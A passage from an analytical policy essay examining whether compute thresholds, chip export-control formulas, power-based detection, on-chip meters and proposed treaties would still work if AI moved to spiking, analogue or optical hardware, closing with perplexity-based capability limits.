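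| Analogue crossbar | Adds up currents along a wire | Only by inference from the size of the table | Unclear | Unclear |
| Optical processor | Dims and combines beams of light | Only by inference from the size of the table | Unclear | Unclear |

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines allow developers to estimate training computation in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak rate and the utilisation, or they can work out how many operations the model's design requires. The first method is hard to apply to a crossbar, which has no peak rate in floating-point operations. The second works on any device that carries out a known multiplication. Applying a D-by-F weight matrix to one token takes 2DF operations on a GPU, and a regulator could count the same number for a crossbar or an optical chip.

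This is less straightforward for a spiking network, because the number of additions depends on how often its units fire. In the earlier example, with 10% of units firing over 4 steps, it does 0.4 additions for each multiply-and-add in a dense network. A multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so the spiking count is a fifth of the dense one. The same training run could then come to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations if it is counted like a dense network's, or 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> if only the additions performed are counted, and the EU's line falls between the two. Both conventions are defensible, and the law doesn't specify which to use.

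### The claim that thresholds miss brain-inspired chips

Kashif and colleagues go further and call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to brain-inspired chips. They argue that a powerful system could escape notice because its chip computes with occasional spikes and does few floating-point operations. Their main evidence is IBM's NorthPole, which used far less energy per token than an H100.

NorthPole is weak evidence for this claim because it was running an ordinary transformer. A transformer with 3 billion parameters takes about 6 billion operations per token on any chip, so at 28,356 tokens a second the NorthPole server was doing about 170 trillion operations a second. It can't have needed roughly 100 times fewer operations than the H100, as Kashif and colleagues estimate. NorthPole saved energy by keeping the weights close to the arithmetic circuits.

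The thresholds apply to training, but NorthPole only ran a model that had already been trained. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is about 1/37 of the EU's threshold because the model is small, regardless of which chip later runs it. None of the spiking, analogue or optical machines described earlier has trained a language model, so legislators do not yet face the counting problem but can plan for it.

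Kashif and colleagues make a stronger case about chips that keep learning in use. The AI Act counts computation before deployment, but a model that changes its weights with every input has no obvious point at which training ends. They suggest that such chips report what share of their weights has changed over a given period. An auditor could tell from a sudden rise that the model had changed significantly since it passed its tests.

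Their other proposed measure, energy per answer, is a poor substitute for a threshold because it shows how efficient a chip is and almost nothing about how dangerous its model might be. They report that Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while a GPU of similar accuracy uses 10 to 30 millijoules, at least 4,000 times as much.

### Detecting a large training run

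Energy use matters more for detection. According to Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is as much as tens of thousands of American homes. A machine that used a hundredth of the energy could do the same work on a quarter of a megawatt, about what a large supermarket uses. Outsiders would find it much harder to spot a training run of that size. They might still notice the largest runs, because developers would probably use much of the saved energy for more computation.

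Power use is already weak evidence of what a data centre is doing. Ansari points out that it can't distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate simulation, without other signals, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Software that also looks at network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but only where data-centre operators cooperated. One suggested signal is the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-and-add steps, which is high in any network built from dense matrix multiplication. To detect a network built from other operations, investigators would have to retrain the software on new examples, so they would first have to know that the design existed.

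### The export-control formula

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to China. In October 2023 the Department of Commerce adopted a score called total processing performance:

score = 2 × peak multiply-and-add rate (trillions a second) × bit length

An H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second with 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many steps, but each number is half as long, so the score is the same. The rules restrict data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips that have high performance for their area.

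This formula measures dense matrix multiplication. For chips that can handle both sparse and dense matrices, the rules specify the dense rate, so a chip's ability to skip zeros doesn't raise its score. Memory bandwidth doesn't affect the score either, although a separate rule from December 2024 covers high-bandwidth memory. In effect, chips, transformers and the regulation have all adapted to one another. If AI came to depend mainly on a different operation, the score would no longer measure the computing power that matters.

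A note to the entry, 3A090, lists in-memory and neural processors among the types of chip it covers. But the entry applies to chips with "digital processing units", and an analogue crossbar might not have any that do the multiplication. A crossbar also has no fixed bit length, because its precision depends on electrical noise. If one test found it accurate to 4 bits and another to 8, the second would give it twice the score. The department could settle this by specifying how to measure precision.

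An older entry, 4A004, covers "neural computers" and "optical computers" by type, with no minimum score. It defines a neural computer as one whose hardware can change the connections between its components in response to earlier data. That arguably describes Loihi 2, which can learn on the chip, better than NorthPole, which runs fixed weights. The definition of an optical computer requires logic elements made of directly coupled optical devices. Most optical AI processors convert their signals back to electronic form after each layer, so it is unclear whether they qualify.

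These uncertainties have mattered little in practice so far because the devices are weak. Lightmatter's optical processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second. If we treat them as 16-bit operations, its score is about 1,050, well below the line. That low score is a fair measure of what the chip can do, since it has only a fifteenth of an H100's speed.

### Who could make the new chips

Governments can withhold chips mainly because so few factories can make them. According to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2020. Writing in 2024, they doubted that new kinds of hardware would change this soon. They argued that brain-inspired chips were mainly useful for inference and would probably still need the silicon supply chain in the short term, and that optical computing was mostly speculative.

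But a device can depend on silicon factories without needing the most advanced ones. IBM designed NorthPole for a 12-nanometre process, several generations older than the H100's. Optical components are much larger than transistors, so they benefit less from the finest lithography. If a chip from an older factory became competitive for training, many more companies could make it, and controls on ASML's best machines would be much less effective.

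Chinese researchers are working on several such devices. In 2023 a team at Tsinghua University described a chip that classifies images mostly with light. Its electronic part needs only a 180-nanometre process, a technology from around 2000. In 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, a machine with 960 spiking chips and over 2 billion artificial neurons that runs on about 2,000 watts. Neither has trained a competitive language model, and unusual chips tend to look best on small tasks like image classification. But the two projects show that China has the expertise to follow up if one of these approaches starts to work.

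Export controls may encourage that effort. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up innovation in the rival country. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, and points to DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at much lower cost than its American rivals. That example shows what better algorithms can do, but it is weak evidence about new hardware because DeepSeek's models are transformers. Chatham House also accepts that the controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies.

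American policy has been changing too. According to Chatham House, the Trump administration scrapped the previous government's wider export rule in May 2025, then relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including NVIDIA's H200, while adding a 25% tariff. In April 2026 a US House committee advanced several export-control bills, and Congress was also considering a bill that would make companies verify where their chips are. A government that revises its rules this often could quickly add a new type of chip to them, but allies and manufacturers would struggle to plan around them.

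A shift could also make chips easier to withhold. At first, one or two companies would probably make the new device in small numbers and would know every customer. Kashif and colleagues describe the supply chain for brain-inspired chips as immature, with small production runs and few vendors. The companies' home government would have even more control over the device than the US government has over GPUs, and other governments would have less. If NVIDIA instead added the necessary circuits to its own chips, supply would stay about as concentrated as it is now.

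### Cheaper operations and fewer operations

Even if regulators can count every operation, the threshold may pick out the wrong models after a hardware shift. The kind of error depends on whether the new machine makes each operation cheaper or the new architecture needs fewer operations.

If operations become cheaper, a threshold still covers the same models, but more developers can afford to reach it. Sastry and colleagues argue that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations affects only large companies, because renting the computing power would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions, an H100 at $5.60 an hour and 30% utilisation, give about $520 million. If operations were 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to about $5 million, which many start-ups could pay. California's law only partly addresses this, because it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue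 above $500 million, so a start-up with a new chip could train a model above the threshold and have only the lighter duties.

If a new architecture needs fewer operations to reach the same capability, some models that would once have exceeded the threshold will fall below it. With a fivefold saving, a model trained with just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations would match a transformer trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Ordinary algorithmic progress has the same effect more slowly, so a threshold that nobody updates will fail even without a hardware shift. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of 5 in about 18 months and by a factor of 100 in a little over four years.

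### The access effect and the performance effect

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of ability, and the performance effect is that a developer with a given budget can build a better model. The developers with the most computation also benefit from the performance effect, so they stay ahead. Sastry and colleagues therefore conclude that a few companies will continue to build the most capable models as long as extra computation brings gains, and that regulators can still influence them through their chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that careful leading developers could use their head start to develop defences before a dangerous ability spreads.

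This reasoning assumes that everybody gets the efficiency gain at about the same time. That would be roughly true if a new design ran on installed GPUs, and the access effect would then be large and quick. But if the design needed a new chip, the chip's first owner would get a performance effect while everyone else got nothing. There might even be fewer companies at the frontier, which would make them easier to supervise. However, the new leader might be a company that regulators were not already watching, and it might have little experience testing dangerous models.

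### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", published a broader criticism of thresholds in 2024. Ansari quotes her view that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her concerns is that a model can do more by reasoning for longer during inference, without any additional training. Better memory would make long reasoning cheaper, so it could raise the risk from a model without changing the amount of training computation, which is what the law measures.

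Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using them as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a way to update them. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review thresholds at least once a year. Thresholds have a practical advantage over most alternatives, because a developer can estimate training compute before training begins and a regulator can check it afterwards.

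The laws partly follow this advice. The AI Act instructs the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold when "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make it necessary. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark performance and number of users. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027. But Ansari notes that the AI Act has no automatic formula for updates, and that experts have so far recommended raising its threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. Ordinary models keep crossing the current threshold, whereas a more efficient architecture would call for a lower one.

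Regulators could do both by setting separate lines for different architectures. Biden's order set a precedent by using 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10<sup>26</sup> for others. But a single conversion factor would not be enough if the new architecture scaled differently. In the earlier example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, architecture B needs 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to match a transformer trained with 10<sup>25</sup>, a fivefold saving. To match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, it needs 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, an eightfold saving. The regulator would need a measured scaling law for B to set the right line.

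Whether regulators could revise the rule in time depends on the kind of shift. When the Commission amends the AI Act's threshold, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and the process takes most of a year. A design that needed a new chip would give regulators about two years' warning, which should be enough if they were following the research, but one that ran on existing GPUs could spread within months, before they finished revising the rule.

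### Building controls into chips

Existing rules rely on figures that developers and data centres report themselves. Some researchers want chips to record this data instead. Ansari examines 20 ways of using hardware for regulation and finds that those already available are mostly monitoring and administrative tools, such as billing records, power readings and inspections. Those an international treaty would need most, including meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still require research.

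A meter could use the performance counters that chips such as the H100 already contain, or a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. In another design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each deduct from an allowance of computation. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add about half a percent to the H100's 80 billion.

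Such mechanisms could take too long to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Governments can require these mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that China's investment in its own industry could end that period in about the same time. Both dates are uncertain, and the experts cited in the paper disagree about how far behind China is.

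The second estimate looks reasonable given how quickly the stock of chips grows. At the 2.5-fold annual growth in sales that Epoch AI reports, chips from the latest two years would make up 84% of all the computing power ever sold, and chips from the latest four years 97%. But the same growth would help an unmetered rival chip spread. A hardware shift could also make part of the engineering obsolete. A crossbar performs no floating-point operations for a circuit to count, so engineers would have to design another meter and wait for a new generation of chips. Methods that don't depend on how a chip computes, such as registering each chip and checking its location, would be affected much less.

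### A treaty that limits training and research

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would ban training runs above about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. According to Forethought, the draft assumes that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the limit in five years would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. The draft would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, a measure it describes as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

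Forethought thinks the case for restricting research is weaker than the draft implies. If most past efficiency gains depended on larger training runs, a cap would slow algorithmic progress too. Forethought estimates that efficiency at a fixed scale doubles every 13 months. At that rate, five years of progress would improve efficiency 25-fold instead of 243-fold, and by less without another invention like the transformer.

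Forethought draws the opposite conclusion about *AI 2040*, a plan that would slow research but let training runs grow from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> operations by 2035. Forethought argues that as runs got larger, the best new algorithms would have such a big advantage that researchers would almost certainly notice them.

A cap on operations would still work well if hardware became cheaper, because a new chip would make a permitted run less expensive without making it any larger. It would be less effective against an architecture that needed fewer operations. In the earlier example, if architecture B were trained right up to a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, it would match a transformer trained with 4.2 times as much computation. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>, B's advantage would be 13-fold. The cap would therefore limit much of the benefit of a better exponent, but none of the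 benefit of a fixed multiplier. Forethought's argument depends on the next big improvement having a better exponent, as the transformer did, and nobody can know that in advance.

### Yardsticks that do not depend on hardware

A regulator could avoid most of these problems by measuring what models can do. A test of whether a model can help design a weapon gives the same result whether the model runs on a GPU or a crossbar. The British government's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, by agreement with developers. But such tests come after training, and they can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Testers also have to replace them often as models improve.

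Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a more general measure. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his post of 22 November suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability the model gave to each actual token)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and, with natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69. Log-perplexity is the kind of error that scaling laws describe. A limit based on it would therefore apply to architecture B when it reached the transformer's level, however few operations its training took and whatever chip it used.

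Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would cross a limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up.

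OpenAI's figures show why counting operations may not be enough. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the results of 13 models on a fixed set of code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a better guide than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. The faster rate also leaves little time to respond. Models would cross Pachocki's range from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the old rate.

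Companies are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log error of 910. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.54. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. The companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had used in training.

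Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and an author of one of the first scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's own results and calls the measure an excellent research tool, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Developers could also game it easily. And a limit on the first stage would push them to do more reinforcement learning, so models could keep becoming more capable while their perplexity stayed the same.

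A hardware shift would add another problem, because perplexity may not be comparable across very different designs. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, though people are far more capable in other ways. A brain-like learner of the kind Steve Byrnes expects might also be highly capable and still have a poor perplexity. Perplexity doesn't depend on the chip, and it is largely independent of the architecture among models trained to predict text, but it could badly underestimate the abilities of a system that learned in another way.

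Other measures track activity inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first two would still be meaningful after a hardware shift. Outsiders can't observe any of them, so Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. Evaluators with such access could also see which chips and architectures a company was using, which could reveal a shift before it appeared in a released model.
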